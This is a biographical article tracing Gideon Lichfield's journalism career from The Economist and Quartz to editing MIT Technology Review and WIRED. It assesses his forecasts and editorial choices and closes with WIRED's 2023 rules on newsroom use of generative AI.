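# Gideon Lichfield: a career in journalism, from The Economist to Futurepolis

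## Reporting for The Economist and helping to found Quartz, 1996–2017

Gideon Lichfield, born in 1971, is a British journalist who spent sixteen years at The Economist, helped to start the business news site Quartz, and then edited two American technology magazines, MIT Technology Review and WIRED. Since 2024 he has written Futurepolis, a newsletter about ways to redesign democratic government. His posts so far:

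- **1996–2012:** The Economist. Science writer in London; correspondent in Mexico City (from about 1998), Moscow (2002–04) and Jerusalem (2005–08); then website and media editing jobs in New York
- **2012–17:** Quartz, as global news editor and later senior editor
- **2014–15:** fellow at Data & Society, a research institute in New York
- **2017–21:** editor in chief of MIT Technology Review
- **2021–23:** global editorial director of WIRED and editor in chief of its US edition
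- **Since 2024:** author of Futurepolis, with policy fellowships at Berkeley (2024–25) and Harvard (2025–26)

He studied physics and philosophy at Bristol University and then earned a master's degree in the philosophy of social science at the London School of Economics, according to The Org's *Gideon Lichfield*, a profile in a business directory. He drew on both subjects in his journalism. In Moscow he likened Vladimir Putin to a qubit, a quantum computer's unit of information, which can be in a mixture of two states. At Quartz he called his plan for organizing a newsroom a "phenomenology".

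### Sixteen years, mostly unsigned

Lichfield joined The Economist's science desk in 1996. He left Britain in 1998, according to the Online News Association's *Gideon Lichfield*, which fits a start in Mexico City at about that time. He said in Jackson School Journal's *Interview with Gideon Lichfield* (2015) that he spent two years in Moscow, beginning in 2002. PBS dated his Jerusalem posting from 2005 to 2008 when it published Brown's *Aaron Brown Interview* (2009), although Lichfield said in the interview that he had spent four years in the region. He moved to New York in 2009, according to 1619 Education's *Gideon Lichfield*.

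Lichfield told Jackson School Journal that as a correspondent he arrived with a couple of names, asked everyone he met for more, and accepted every invitation. He learned Spanish from scratch on the job, already had some Russian, and had spoken Hebrew at home, but he said his Arabic never got very good.

In New York he moved from reporting to the business of publishing. By June 2009 he was deputy editor of Economist.com. He also ran the editorial side of Economist Education, an in-house startup for business executives, and taught a graduate course in foreign reporting at New York University. The World Economic Forum's *Gideon Lichfield* dates the course to 2011. By 2012 he was media editor, a beat that Adweek's *Lichfield Joins Atlantic as Quartz Global News Editor* describes as entertainment, the news industry, publishing and technology's effects on society.

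Ordinary articles in The Economist carry no byline, so readers cannot reliably tell which of its reports from Mexico, Russia and Israel Lichfield wrote. Special reports (earlier called surveys), which are long multi-part supplements on one country or subject, do carry their author's name. He also signed a few pieces elsewhere, including a 2008 article for Prospect on J Street, then a new liberal pro-Israel lobby in Washington. But his three special reports are the fullest evidence of how he thought in these years, and all contain judgments specific enough to check against later events.

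### Mexico, Russia, Israel

In July 2000 Mexican voters ended 71 years of government by the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). That October Lichfield (2000), in *Revolution ends, change begins*, asked how the party's legacy would hinder the new president, Vicente Fox. He based his answer on how the PRI had ruled. The party rarely used force and committed fraud only as a last resort; he called it "not so much a strict father as a rich, if whimsical, uncle". It paid union leaders for their members' votes, gave land to millions of peasants, and kept newspapers loyal with cheap newsprint and government advertising. At times it funded opposition parties to give its critics an outlet and keep them divided.

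Lichfield concluded that an election could remove the party from office and leave most of this in place. Mexico had an open economy growing at about 7% a year and its first investment-grade credit rating. It also had courts and police that did not work well, a large untaxed economy and many rural plots too small to compete with foreign farms. The gap between the prosperous north and the south was widening. He also cautioned against gloom, arguing that many of these problems had been worse ten years before, that much of Latin America shared them, and that the PRI deserved credit for having prevented another civil war.

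The PRI won back the presidency in 2012 and held it for six years. This is consistent with Lichfield's view that getting the party "out of the country's system" would take far longer than voting it out, though there are other possible explanations, most obviously disappointment with Fox's own party. Lichfield also offered the reassurance that violence was far more extreme in Colombia. But Mexico's murder rate climbed after the government sent the army against the drug cartels in 2006, and by the end of the 2010s it was about as high as Colombia's.

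His Russia survey of May 2004 argued that there was much truth in two opposing views of Putin's Russia (Lichfield, 2004). Foreign investors saw growth, order and a reforming president, while liberals in Russia and the West saw a former KGB officer who had muzzled the press, tamed parliament and was now persecuting Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man. Lichfield argued that Putin wanted a strong Russia and was pursuing it through both a freer economy and less free politics. But he thought people exaggerated how much Putin had personally done in either direction. He considered the new prosperity fragile and the shrinking of freedom "less clear-cut than it seems", because orders from the top did not explain all of it. He was encouraged by businesses that were fighting the bureaucracy and by citizens who were starting to build democracy from below.

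That last hope was mostly disappointed, and the survey as a whole gave Putin too much benefit of the doubt. In an aside sharper than the main argument, Lichfield called the term just beginning Putin's last, "unless a servile parliament changes the constitution". Putin got round the term limit in 2008 by serving as prime minister, and returned as president in 2012. In 2020 he had the constitution changed so that he could run again, and two years later he invaded Ukraine.

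Lichfield's later account of this story is a little neater than what he wrote at the time. He told Jackson School Journal that people were still unsure about Putin in 2002, and that over his two years in Moscow it became very clear that Putin was an authoritarian. In this account, the arrest of Khodorkovsky and the breakup of his oil company, Yukos, settled the question. But the arrest came in October 2003, seven months before a survey that still treated the question as half open. Lichfield compared Putin to a qubit in a 2003 Moscow Times article, during the same period of doubt, and by 2015 he was happy to say which of the two states Putin had turned out to be in.

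The Israel report appeared in April 2008, a month before the country's sixtieth anniversary. The Jewish Chronicle (2008) named Lichfield as the author of the report's opening article. Since a special report normally has a single author, he very probably wrote the other nine parts too. He asked what Israel would look like in 2040, and borrowed two scenarios from the political scientist Yehezkel Dror. In the good one, Israel's population has grown by half and includes two-thirds of the world's Jews, a viable Palestinian state exists, and Israel's Arab citizens, free of discrimination, accept the state's Jewish identity. In the bad one, the ablest Jews have left, and the state is fractious, no longer Zionist and in permanent conflict with the Palestinians. Lichfield thought the Israel of 2008 was closer to the bad scenario.

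His reason was political. A Tel Aviv blogger's post, *60th "celebrations" 1* (2008), quoted the central passage, in which he argued that the main threat to Israel was its blocked political system, "not Palestinian missiles or an Iranian nuclear bomb". The system gave small interest groups too much power and let short-term politics override long-term goals. The economy was the other weak point. Outside high technology and a few export niches, he wrote, traditional industries employed more than half the workforce and were about half as productive as America's.

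The Jerusalem Post's *Cheer up economist* responded with its own figures: more than 3% annual growth in output per person for four years, the world's highest research spending as a share of the economy, and more companies on the NASDAQ exchange than any country except the United States and Canada. It conceded the inequality and the poor schools but objected to the step from economic worries to doubts about the future of Zionism. World Politics Review's *Israel at 60* was kinder, calling the report critical "yet largely fair", and Weiss (2008), writing for the Jewish feminist magazine Lilith, found it refreshing to see Israel's problems treated like those of any other country.

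Lichfield has the stronger case on politics, and the Jerusalem Post has the stronger case on the economy. Israel held five general elections between April 2019 and November 2022 because no coalition would hold together. The report attributed Israel's success in the internet boom to one-off luck, but in 2017 Intel paid about $15 billion for Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that makes driving software. A forecast that ultra-Orthodox Jews would still be only 8% of the population in 2020 was much too low; the figure was about 12%.

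The passage on Gaza is the hardest to score. Lichfield warned that rocket fire might soon lead Israel to launch a massive operation to destroy Hamas's power there, and that this could end Mahmoud Abbas's time as the Palestinian leader in the West Bank. Israeli troops entered Gaza nine months later but left Hamas in charge. Israel did not go to war with the declared aim of destroying Hamas until October 2023, after the Hamas attack on southern Israel, and Abbas was still in office then.

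### Two accounts of one conflict

Lichfield explained how he had approached the Jerusalem job in two interviews after he left it. In June 2009 he chose books on the conflict for Five Books' *Perspectives on Israel and Palestine*. He said he had started from a "liberalish, intellectualish, Jewish" circle in North London, where people believed in a two-state solution without questioning it. He had visited Israel often but had never tried to look at the conflict from a more neutral position.

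*The Yellow Wind*, by the Israeli novelist David Grossman, changed this. Grossman went to live among Palestinians and wrote down what they told him. Lichfield admired how he let a farmer speak without getting between the farmer and the reader, and thought journalists should do the same. He admitted that he seldom got to do so himself, because The Economist had little room for long quotations or individual lives, and its writers filtered everything through their own analysis. He still kept Grossman's standard in mind, and tried at least to present people's views so that readers could assess them.

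A month later the broadcaster Aaron Brown interviewed him for PBS about *Heart of Jenin*, a documentary about a Palestinian father who donated the organs of his son, whom Israeli soldiers had killed, to Israeli children. Brown repeatedly suggested that the two peoples could not make peace until each accepted the other's story. Lichfield agreed that neither side understood the other's story. Many Israelis did not see how much of being Palestinian was about the land itself, and many Palestinians did not see what centuries of exile and persecution meant to Jews. But he argued that this kind of recognition was more likely to follow a political settlement than to precede one. Israel wanted the Palestinians to give up the right of refugees to return before talks began, and Palestinians heard this as a demand to confess that they had never had a claim to the land.

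Lichfield attributed the lack of a settlement mostly to institutions. Israeli governments were coalitions of four or five parties, so a small party could bring one down, and the small parties were usually right-wing or religious. This was why the largest concessions had come from leaders whom the right could not outflank, such as Menachem Begin in Sinai and Ariel Sharon in Gaza. He also objected to treating nations as if they were people who would learn from enough suffering, because millions of people do not learn as one person does, and those at the extremes often make the decisions.

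Lichfield admired reporting that stayed close to individuals, as with Grossman's farmer, but his own strength was describing the systems they were stuck in. When asked for a reason to hope, he could offer only that Israelis at the grassroots were asking how to restructure their system of government and bring the political center back into decisions. That question later became his main subject.

### Quartz and its obsessions

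In May 2012 The Atlantic's parent company hired Lichfield as global news editor of Quartz, a business news site due to open that autumn. Its editor in chief, Kevin Delaney, said he wanted someone who was both a journalist and "an amazing thinker about digital media" (Roush, 2012, *Quartz, Atlantic’s forthcoming biz news site, hires Economist media editor*).

Quartz sought much the same readers as The Economist, people with money and an interest in world affairs, but reached them differently. Lichfield told Jackson School Journal that at a weekly magazine, somebody else has already solved distribution and the writer thinks only about the journalism. Quartz's staff designed the site for phones and assumed that most readers would arrive at a single story because somebody had shared it. Each story therefore had to attract readers on its own, and the writer had to think about its headline, its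 timing and how it would spread.

Much of Lichfield's job was also to establish working practices for the new publication. MediaPost's *Gideon Lichfield Named Global Editorial Director, 'Wired'* credits him with the ethics policy and the style guide, with supervising the newsroom, and with editing the Quartz Daily Brief, a morning email. That account dates from his appointment to WIRED in 2021, when his new employer had reason to present his record favorably. The Daily Brief drew independent praise. It told readers what they had missed overnight and what to look for in the day ahead, and LaFrance, in *The rise of the fluid beat structure*, contrasted it with a Washington Post email that merely listed headlines by newspaper section.

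Quartz's idea about how to divide up the work attracted the most attention. A week before the launch, Lichfield published *On Elephants, Obsessions and Wicked Problems* (2012), an essay against the beat, the fixed subject such as "energy" or "real estate" that a newspaper assigns to a reporter. He argued that beats reflect the needs of a printed newspaper more than they reflect the world. A paper came in sections, each section needed an editor and writers, and covering every beat let the paper sell itself as comprehensive. He saw no point in being comprehensive online, where readers can visit hundreds of other sites for free, yet most sites had kept the old sections in their menus.

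Quartz would organize its reporters around "obsessions" instead of beats. These were large changes in the world, and the editors would replace them as the world changed. A reporter might cover "Chinese investment in Africa" rather than "China", or "climate change" rather than "the environment". Lichfield's practical reason was that such subjects run across politics, economics and technology, so no single beat reporter sees the whole. He compared beat reporters to the blind men in the Indian parable who each touch one part of an elephant and name a different object. His philosophical reason was that people who notice a change want to know what caused it and do not care which department it belongs to, so a newsroom built on obsessions would be closer to how readers experience the world.

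He acknowledged the difficulties. Institutions train specialists, and a reporter needs years to learn several fields well enough to connect them. Reasonable people will disagree about which changes deserve an obsession and where each one ends. Many of the best subjects are also "wicked problems", a policy studies term for problems that nobody can define to everyone's satisfaction and that are always symptoms of some other problem. Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, had urged reporters to take these on in a talk that June, *Covering Wicked Problems* (2012). Lichfield ended his essay without a solution, leaving Quartz to find one as it went.

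Within four days, Anderson (2012) published the best reply, *What happens when news organizations move from “beats” to “obsessions”?*, in Nieman Lab, Harvard's site on the future of news. He argued that beats had a purpose Lichfield had left out. A government agency produces hearings and reports on a routine, and a reporter with a matching routine is best placed to watch it. Much of the press's power to expose corruption comes from that routine, and reporters don't acquire it by following a theme around the world. Anderson admired the essay and thought the experiment might be worth trying, but he called it a gamble because Quartz was betting that readers who understood how the world fits together could do some of the work of holding power to account. The stakes were low for a business site with no city hall to cover, but they would be much higher for a local newspaper that copied the approach.

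In *Mona Lisa Stopped Smiling*, Cohn (2013) wanted to go further than Lichfield and abolish the article as well as the beat. Cohn was the founding editor of Circa, a news app. Instead of publishing separate articles that were then left unchanged, Circa's editors kept one running story for each subject and alerted its followers whenever a new fact changed it. Circa closed in 2015.

After Quartz had used obsessions for more than a year, LaFrance judged that they had not produced a new kind of journalism, though they clearly influenced how Quartz worked. When the Los Angeles Times hired the Quartz editor S. Mitra Kalita in 2015, its managers mentioned the obsessions and the Daily Brief among their reasons, The Washington Times (2015) reported. According to D Magazine, The Dallas Morning News told each reporter to develop an obsession during a reorganization that also brought layoffs and made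 staff reapply for their jobs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is the quest for profits and clicks killing local news* attributed the Dallas change to the pursuit of web traffic, which is close to what Anderson had feared. At Quartz itself, the word eventually became the name of a daily email about a single, often whimsical subject. The blogger behind One Man and His Blog called the email "rather wonderful" but deleted it unread some days. These examples are evidence that the idea spread, but it is harder to tell whether it improved anyone's reporting.

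In 2012 Lichfield had also wanted journalism to move toward scientific standards, with something like a system of citations, but he dropped this ambition. Three years later he told Jackson School Journal that the field was nowhere near organizing its facts that way and might never get there.

### Fiction at Data & Society

In 2014 Lichfield joined the first group of fellows at Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. Data & Society's *Gideon Lichfield* dates the fellowship to 2014–15, while the Ash Center's *Gideon Lichfield*, a Harvard biography, gives only 2015. He stayed at Quartz during the fellowship. He was a senior editor there when Jackson School Journal interviewed him in autumn 2015, and Roush (2017), in *Quartz's Lichfield named editor of MIT Tech Review*, noted that he still held that post when he left for MIT Technology Review two years later.

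His project was to use speculative fiction, stories set in imagined futures or altered worlds, to explain complicated technical and social questions to a wide public. He wrote science fiction about the social and political consequences of new technology. A reporter covering a technology that barely exists mostly quotes people's guesses about it, while a fiction writer can show a person living with the results and let readers judge whether that life looks tolerable. Fiction also gave him room to write about individual lives, which he had missed at The Economist. A story proves nothing, however, because its author chooses the outcome. He returned to speculative fiction at MIT Technology Review, where he edited the anthology *Make Shift*.

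## Remaking MIT Technology Review, 2017–2021

Lichfield became editor in chief of MIT Technology Review in December 2017. The magazine, founded in 1899, reports on technologies as they come out of the laboratory. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns it outright, through a nonprofit company, and pays part of its costs. It was a sleepy alumni magazine until the late 1990s, when a new editor began selling it on newsstands. Circulation rose from about 90,000 to 320,000, according to *Amplifying the Institution’s Mission*, McMurray's profile of the magazine's creative director, Eric Mongeon.

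Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, the publisher who hired Lichfield, had also worked at The Economist. MIT brought her in at the end of 2015 to modernize the magazine. The next year she told Watkins, in *Here's what's happening at MIT Technology Review*, that she saw a gap between academic journals, which few outsiders read, and magazines like WIRED, which serious people might read mainly for enjoyment. She also found it odd that MIT, of all places, had a magazine so tied to print. Its website had carried original daily news since 2005, although *Lessons from MIT Technology Review's digital transformation*, an article from the magazine publishers' trade association FIPP, wrongly states that the magazine existed only in print when she arrived. But Mongeon recalled that an earlier attempt to publish online first had gone badly, with editors missing deadlines and the print edition suffering.

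In the MIT Technology Review announcement of his appointment, Bramson-Boudreau said Lichfield would help make the magazine the leading voice on new technologies and their effects on business and society. He would run the journalism across the website, newsletters, print magazine and live events, while she handled pricing and distribution.

### A magazine with a mission

MIT Technology Review (2018) relaunched on June 27 with a new design and mission statement, which Lichfield explained in a letter to readers. When the magazine relaunched twenty years earlier, he wrote, its rivals were promising readers that technology would make them richer and sexier. Since then, fake news, election hacking and immensely powerful technology companies had emerged. He quoted the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral", and concluded that people decide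 what a technology does and could make better decisions.

He divided these people into makers, who build technology and usually think too much about financial success; users, who don't see how gradually and deeply their lives are changing; and framers, who write laws and rules for inventions they rarely understand. He argued that it was no longer enough for journalists to explain technology, and that they should try to make it "more of a force for good" by helping all three groups make better decisions.

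This argument applies better to users and framers than to makers. A legislator who doesn't understand an invention can learn about it from a magazine. But Lichfield himself describes makers as choosing badly because of money, and an executive who knows what harm a product does may still sell it. Lichfield also didn't say in the letter who decides what counts as good.

Lichfield changed the purpose of the print edition too. Most magazines by then filled their pages with the best of what they had already run online. From July 2018, each print issue would cover a single theme at length, like a book, while the website kept the usual mix of short news and long reports. The first theme was AI, big technology companies and the economy. The format owes something to Quartz's obsessions, but he had come to accept beats. The MIT Technology Review (2018) press release listed new ones for the website,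 including cyborgs and the future of computing.

Several readers told Lichfield they disliked the themed issues, but he went ahead with them. Bramson-Boudreau had a commercial reason for them, according to a Nieman Lab report cited by Roush (2018) in *MIT Tech Review doubles down on print edition*. She wanted to give people a better reason to buy the $79.95 annual package, which added event discounts and an ad-free site to the $29.95 print subscription with online access. She said a magazine that comes out six times a year doesn't serve its readers well by reprinting everything.

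The design firm Pentagram created the new look, which drew on the magazine's austere covers of the 1960s. Mongeon, whom Lichfield and Bramson-Boudreau had persuaded to return as creative director, found it too rigid for the range of subjects and later loosened it. The magazine kept the single-theme issues. One in the fall of 2018 was about how to save democracy from technology, and Lichfield discussed it in a talk for Columbia University's Brown Institute, *Rethinking Tech, Ethics, and Democracy with MIT Tech Review’s Gideon Lichfield*. Others covered war, youth and prediction. For the prediction issue, Lichfield asked participants at the World Economic Forum in Davos to name one thing that would happen by 2030 that most people didn't realize.

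He also kept reporting, often on quantum computing. In October 2019, Google was about to announce that its quantum processor had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Lichfield and his colleague Konstantin Kakaes reported IBM's objection that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. Two days after that report, Lichfield published an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

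### Newsletters, events and subscriptions

Bramson-Boudreau's business plan was to find narrow subjects with devoted readers. The magazine started newsletters on AI, blockchain and the future of work, partly because, as she told FIPP, people who signed up for one might buy a ticket to a conference on the same subject. She dated the work newsletter to about 2016, so the plan began before Lichfield arrived. She treated advertising as quick money and expected the magazine to depend on its readers in the long run.

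By December 2020 MIT Technology Review was charging $50 a year for digital access, $80 for digital and print, and $100 for a premium subscription. The $80 price was more than two and a half times what print with online access had cost in 2018. The magazine reserved its AI newsletter, The Algorithm, for subscribers. The pandemic had removed most newsstand sales, because the buyers were mainly business travelers, and Bramson-Boudreau withdrew the magazine from newsstands. According to McMurray's profile, which dates from after that decision, the staff was producing up to 40 online stories a week, four podcasts and five events a year.

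It is hard to tell how much of the commercial result was due to Lichfield. In about 2025, four years after Lichfield left, Sciaudone reported in *MIT Technology Review’s Evolution From Print* that the magazine had 54,000 paying subscribers, that MIT bought another 130,000 copies for its alumni, and that annual revenue was $20 million, double the 2016 figure. The magazine still needed MIT to cover its losses.

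The masthead during Lichfield's tenure, listed in MIT Technology Review's *Our mission*, included both old and new staff. David Rotman, who had run the magazine before him, stayed on as editor at large. Niall Firth, formerly of New Scientist, was news editor. Karen Hao, a young reporter who had worked at Quartz, joined in 2018 to cover AI.

### Reporting on its owner

In 2019 the magazine had to cover a scandal at the university that owned it. That July, federal agents arrested the financier Jeffrey Epstein for sex trafficking. He had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution, and had given MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, most of it after that conviction. Joi Ito, who directed MIT's Media Lab and had sat on MIT Technology Review's board since 2015, had accepted some of the gifts.

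On September 4 Hao and her colleague Angela Chen reported on a closed meeting at which Ito apologized to the lab. Near the end Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, said he had advised Ito to take Epstein's money and would give the same advice again. Columbia Journalism Review credited the two reporters with the story. In their headline, which LittleSis' *Jeffrey Epstein and Nicholas Negroponte have/had a generic relationship* reproduces, Negroponte called the gifts justified. *Media Lab Cofounder Nicholas Negroponte defends Joi Ito* (2019), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that he then told the Boston Globe he meant "based on what we knew at the time", and that taking the money with present knowledge would not be justified. His clarification qualifies the headline but confirms that he gave the advice.

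Ito resigned from the lab on September 7 and left the magazine's board the same day. Lichfield shared the byline on that story with Chen and Hao. Three days later MIT Technology Review published a statement about its ties to the lab. Senior MIT officers held most of the seats on the magazine's board, and it took money from MIT's general budget. It held conferences in the Media Lab's building, and in exchange let some of the lab's corporate members attend free or at a discount. It had received no money from the lab or from Ito.

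Chen and Lichfield followed with an article on seven dilemmas that the scandal created for universities. They asked what a clear, lasting policy on acceptable donors would look like. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Funding for Universities*, a summary of the article, cited MIT's refusal to cut funding ties with Saudi Arabia as a sign of how hard such a policy would be to achieve.

The magazine was just as direct in January 2020, when a law firm hired by MIT published its findings. MIT Technology Review named the administrators who had approved Epstein's gifts on condition that the gifts stay anonymous, and quoted an email in which MIT's treasurer wrote that the university could accept seven-figure sums this way. It also reported that Epstein had visited the campus nine times and that Media Lab staff had warned Ito about him as early as 2013.

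This is good evidence of editorial independence. Lichfield put his name to two articles about a scandal involving his employer and a member of his board, and the magazine printed details that embarrassed senior officials. It would have been a harder test if no other outlet had been covering the story. Ronan Farrow revealed the most damaging documents, about how the lab had concealed Epstein's role, in The New Yorker. By September 2019 the story was being reported across the American press, so silence would have harmed the magazine more than reporting did.

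### AI and the OpenAI investigation

Much of the magazine's AI coverage under Lichfield was about trust, bias and who holds power over whom. In 2020 it started a podcast, *In Machines We Trust*, whose early episodes covered face recognition. At the magazine's AI conference that year, Lichfield took part in sessions on trust and bias. The program also had sessions for executives who wanted to use AI on a large scale. The conference was selling advice to some of the makers whose judgment he had questioned in his mission statement.

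The best-remembered piece is Hao's profile of OpenAI, from February 2020. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit lab that promised to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns at a hundred times their money, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Hao spent three days in its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. She found that competition and the need for money had made OpenAI less open than it claimed to be. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) presented the article as a portrait of a company struggling under its own ambition.

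In an email to staff that Hao later obtained, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the article bad but not catastrophic. He accepted as fair its criticism that OpenAI's image no longer matched its reality. He proposed to deal with this mainly by adjusting the company's public messaging, and he considered the leak of internal documents the most serious problem. OpenAI did not speak to Hao again for three years. Later events supported her reporting, as the company restructured in 2025 and dropped the cap on investors' returns.

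Lichfield contributed to the story indirectly, by running a newsroom where a junior reporter could spend months on one company and publish something it hated. Firth, who edited the story, later wrote that Hao had pitched it to him. Hao told The Nerve that she got the job because OpenAI seemed just serious enough for a profile but not for the senior AI reporter. The magazine had underestimated OpenAI, as nearly everybody had, and the story was partly luck.

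### The pandemic essay and *Make Shift*

Lichfield published his most ambitious prediction, *We're not going back to normal*, in MIT Technology Review on March 17, 2020. The day before, President Trump had said that several weeks of focused action could turn the corner on Covid-19. Lichfield argued that the disruption would last far longer and that some of it would be permanent.

He based the first claim on a model that researchers at Imperial College London had just released. In the model, a country closes its schools and most universities, and has people cut their contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, whenever weekly intensive care admissions rise above a threshold such as 100. It lifts these measures when admissions fall below 50, and repeats the cycle until there is a vaccine, which the researchers expected to take at least 18 months. Restrictions would be in force about two-thirds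 of the time. Lichfield wrote that closing schools and isolating only the sick, the old and the exposed would still produce eight times as many critically ill patients as American or British hospitals could handle, and that a single five-month shutdown would only delay the outbreak until winter.

The second claim was Lichfield's own prediction that societies would make it safe to socialize again by identifying people who posed a disease risk and legally discriminating against them. To board a flight, a passenger might have to join a service that tracked their phone and alerted the airline if they had been near infected people. Nightclubs might ask for proof of immunity as they ask for proof of age. He expected that people would accept these measures as they had accepted airport security, and that the poor, gig workers and immigrants would be harmed most.

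The first claim held up well. England went into lockdown three times between March 2020 and January 2021, roughly matching the model's stop-and-start pattern, although no government followed its formula. The vaccine came much sooner than he expected, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. Proof of immunity also came into use in 2021, when Israel, the European Union and New York City introduced vaccine passes of some kind. That December, England required nightclubs to check for vaccination or a negative test.

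Lichfield was wrong about how long the checks would last. England dropped its nightclub rule after about six weeks, and most other places abandoned their passes during 2022. People did not simply get used to the checks, and large crowds marched against them in France and elsewhere. China came closest to his tracked society, with a phone code that decided who could enter a building or board a train, but it too gave up most of the system at the end of 2022. Airport security was a poor comparison because the fear of terrorism persists, while vaccines and earlier infections made Covid-19 much less dangerous to most people within two years.

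The passages about boarding a plane or entering a club resemble the speculative fiction Lichfield had worked on at Data & Society. He later edited *Make Shift: Dispatches from the Post-Pandemic Future*, an anthology MIT Press published in May 2021, two months after he started at WIRED. It is part of Twelve Tomorrows, a series of science fiction collections the magazine had started years earlier. The contributors, including Madeline Ashby, Indrapramit Das, Cory Doctorow and Malka Older, imagined how technology might help people build a fairer world after the pandemic.

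In Ken Liu's "Jaunt", tourists stay at home and see other countries through remote-controlled robots. In Hannu Rajaniemi's "Vaccine Season", a boy carrying a contagious vaccine visits his grandfather, who doesn't want it, and could immunize him with a hug. Lichfield's essay had treated immunity as something a doorman would check, whereas Rajaniemi raised the question of whether the boy has any right to decide for his grandfather.

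## Running WIRED and setting its rules on AI, 2021–2023

Lichfield started at WIRED on March 22, 2021. The magazine first appeared in San Francisco in 1993 and became known for its enthusiastic coverage of digital technology. Condé Nast has owned it since 1998. Lichfield's predecessor, Nicholas Thompson, had overseen the launch of the website's paywall in 2018 and was leaving to run The Atlantic.

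Thompson's title was editor in chief. As global editorial director, Lichfield edited the US edition, as Thompson had, and also set the direction of the editions Condé Nast itself published in Britain, Italy and Japan, according to FIPP's *Condé Nast appoints Gideon Lichfield Global Editorial Director of Wired*. The new title came from a company-wide reorganization that put editors in charge of foreign editions as well as American ones, as KVIA's *Wired names Gideon Lichfield of MIT Tech Review as top editor* explains.

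### Joining the editions

The US and British editions had separate newsrooms and websites. Lichfield chose Greg Williams, who had edited the British edition since 2017, as his deputy. Williams stayed in charge of the British print magazine and events, and took the editorial lead on new business outside the United States, according to FIPP's *Wired appoints Greg Williams Deputy Global Editorial Director*. Lichfield praised the consulting and events income that Williams had built in London and said he wanted to do the same in other countries.

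Within a year, Lichfield announced that WIRED's U.S. and U.K. newsrooms were already working as one and would share many stories but still print two magazines. MediaPost's *'Wired' Merges U.S., U.K. Editions, Enhances Coverage Of International Tech Challenges* pointed out that this news came in the second-to-last paragraph of a 1,580-word essay. Most of the essay was about WIRED's purpose now that so many people blamed technology for their troubles. Much as he had at MIT Technology Review, Lichfield argued that people create change and that a technology can do good and harm at the same time. He wrote that WIRED's subject was a set of challenges, including climate change, health care, global security and the future of democracy, rather than technology as such.

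He took the same view of the industry's latest enthusiasms in a CNN interview at about the start of 2022, Flynn's *Wired's top editor*. He called the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook had just renamed itself after, a "terminological land grab". He had not yet seen a lasting use of cryptocurrency that convinced him it was transformative, but he wanted his reporters to keep looking. He was also uneasy about the coverage of the Facebook Papers, internal documents that a former employee had leaked. WIRED had contributed to that coverage, and he thought the stories mattered in Congress, but he suspected that so many small revelations had tired ordinary readers.

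In December 2022 WIRED launched a Spanish-language edition, based in Mexico City. According to Roush (2022), in *Wired launches Spanish-language edition*, its own website mixed original reporting with translations, and its editor was Urbano Hidalgo, who had been running GQ in the region. In FIPP's *WIRED launches WIRED in Spanish*, Lichfield called the Spanish-speaking world "a natural next step" because its countries were changing fast and faced all the issues WIRED covered elsewhere.

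It is hard to tell how well the global plan worked while he was in charge. Condé Nast put WIRED's monthly reach at 44 million when it appointed him and its global audience at 68.6 million when he appointed Williams. The New Thinking Media Masters podcast gave a figure of 52 million readers by June 2022. These figures evidently measure different things. The podcast's notes also mention a 20% rise in paid subscribers, which is more informative, but don't give the period.

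The later record is mixed. The British website now redirects to the American one, and the British magazine went from six issues a year to four (Maher, 2024, *Wired UK to go quarterly and merge teams with global editions*). Williams and six other London journalists left at the end of 2025, and WIRED stopped printing in Britain. Katie Drummond, Lichfield's successor, said in *Wired pulls plug on UK print edition* (Tobitt, 2026) that she wanted London to cover Britain and Europe better instead of feeling "like an appendage of a US operation". Lichfield's plan had always carried that risk, because the US edition was the senior partner in any merger. The Spanish edition has survived, and so has his broad idea of what WIRED covers. Drummond calls WIRED a general-interest publication, although she puts more weight on scoops than he did.

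Flynn also asked Lichfield how having two white men, himself and Williams, as WIRED's top editors affected its coverage. Lichfield said he didn't know of a direct effect, since story ideas came from every level of the newsroom. But he thought it obliged them to recruit more widely, so that the next generation of leaders could be "not white men". WIRED had audited the diversity of its staff and contributors and was considering an audit of the people it quoted. His answer on coverage was weaker than his answer on hiring, because an editor who has just redefined the magazine's subject has a good deal of influence over which stories people propose.

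Pay caused a more public dispute. In June 2022 the union representing about 65 editorial workers threatened to strike for two days during Amazon's Prime Day sale, when WIRED's product reviews earn a lot of money. The workers said their pay was unfair and wanted Condé Nast to recognize the product reviewers as union members, according to Axios' *Wired's union threatens to strike* (2022). The two sides averted the strike by agreeing on a first contract late on July 11, after nearly 14 months of bargaining, according to The NewsGuild of New York's *WIRED Union Announces Agreement on First-Ever Collective Bargaining Contract with Condé Nast* (2022).

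### Writing the AI rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The same month, CNET, a technology news site, began publishing articles written by generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. By January, when the website Futurism exposed the practice, CNET had published more than 70 of them, and 41 contained errors, according to Goudarzi, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Some also had plagiarized passages. Lichfield told Goudarzi that WIRED needed guidelines so that its writers and editors would know what they could do and readers would know what they were getting.

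Lichfield wrote the first draft of WIRED's rules on AI. Senior editors vetted it, the whole newsroom discussed it at a meeting, and Condé Nast's leadership reviewed it. He described the process in Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023). There was some debate about whether AI could edit a story, write headlines or suggest ideas, but he said almost everyone supported clear limits. WIRED published the rules around the start of March 2023.

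| Use of AI | March 2023 rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a story, or even a few sentences of one | No, unless the AI text is the point of the story and WIRED says so | Errors, bias, dull prose and accidental plagiarism; professional writers should find their own words |
| Editing a story | No | AI may add errors or change the meaning; good cuts require knowing the subject and the readers |
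| Images and video | No | Unsettled lawsuits; photographers depend on sales of stock pictures |
| Suggesting headlines and social media posts | Yes | Staff already wrote many options, and an editor approved the final choice |
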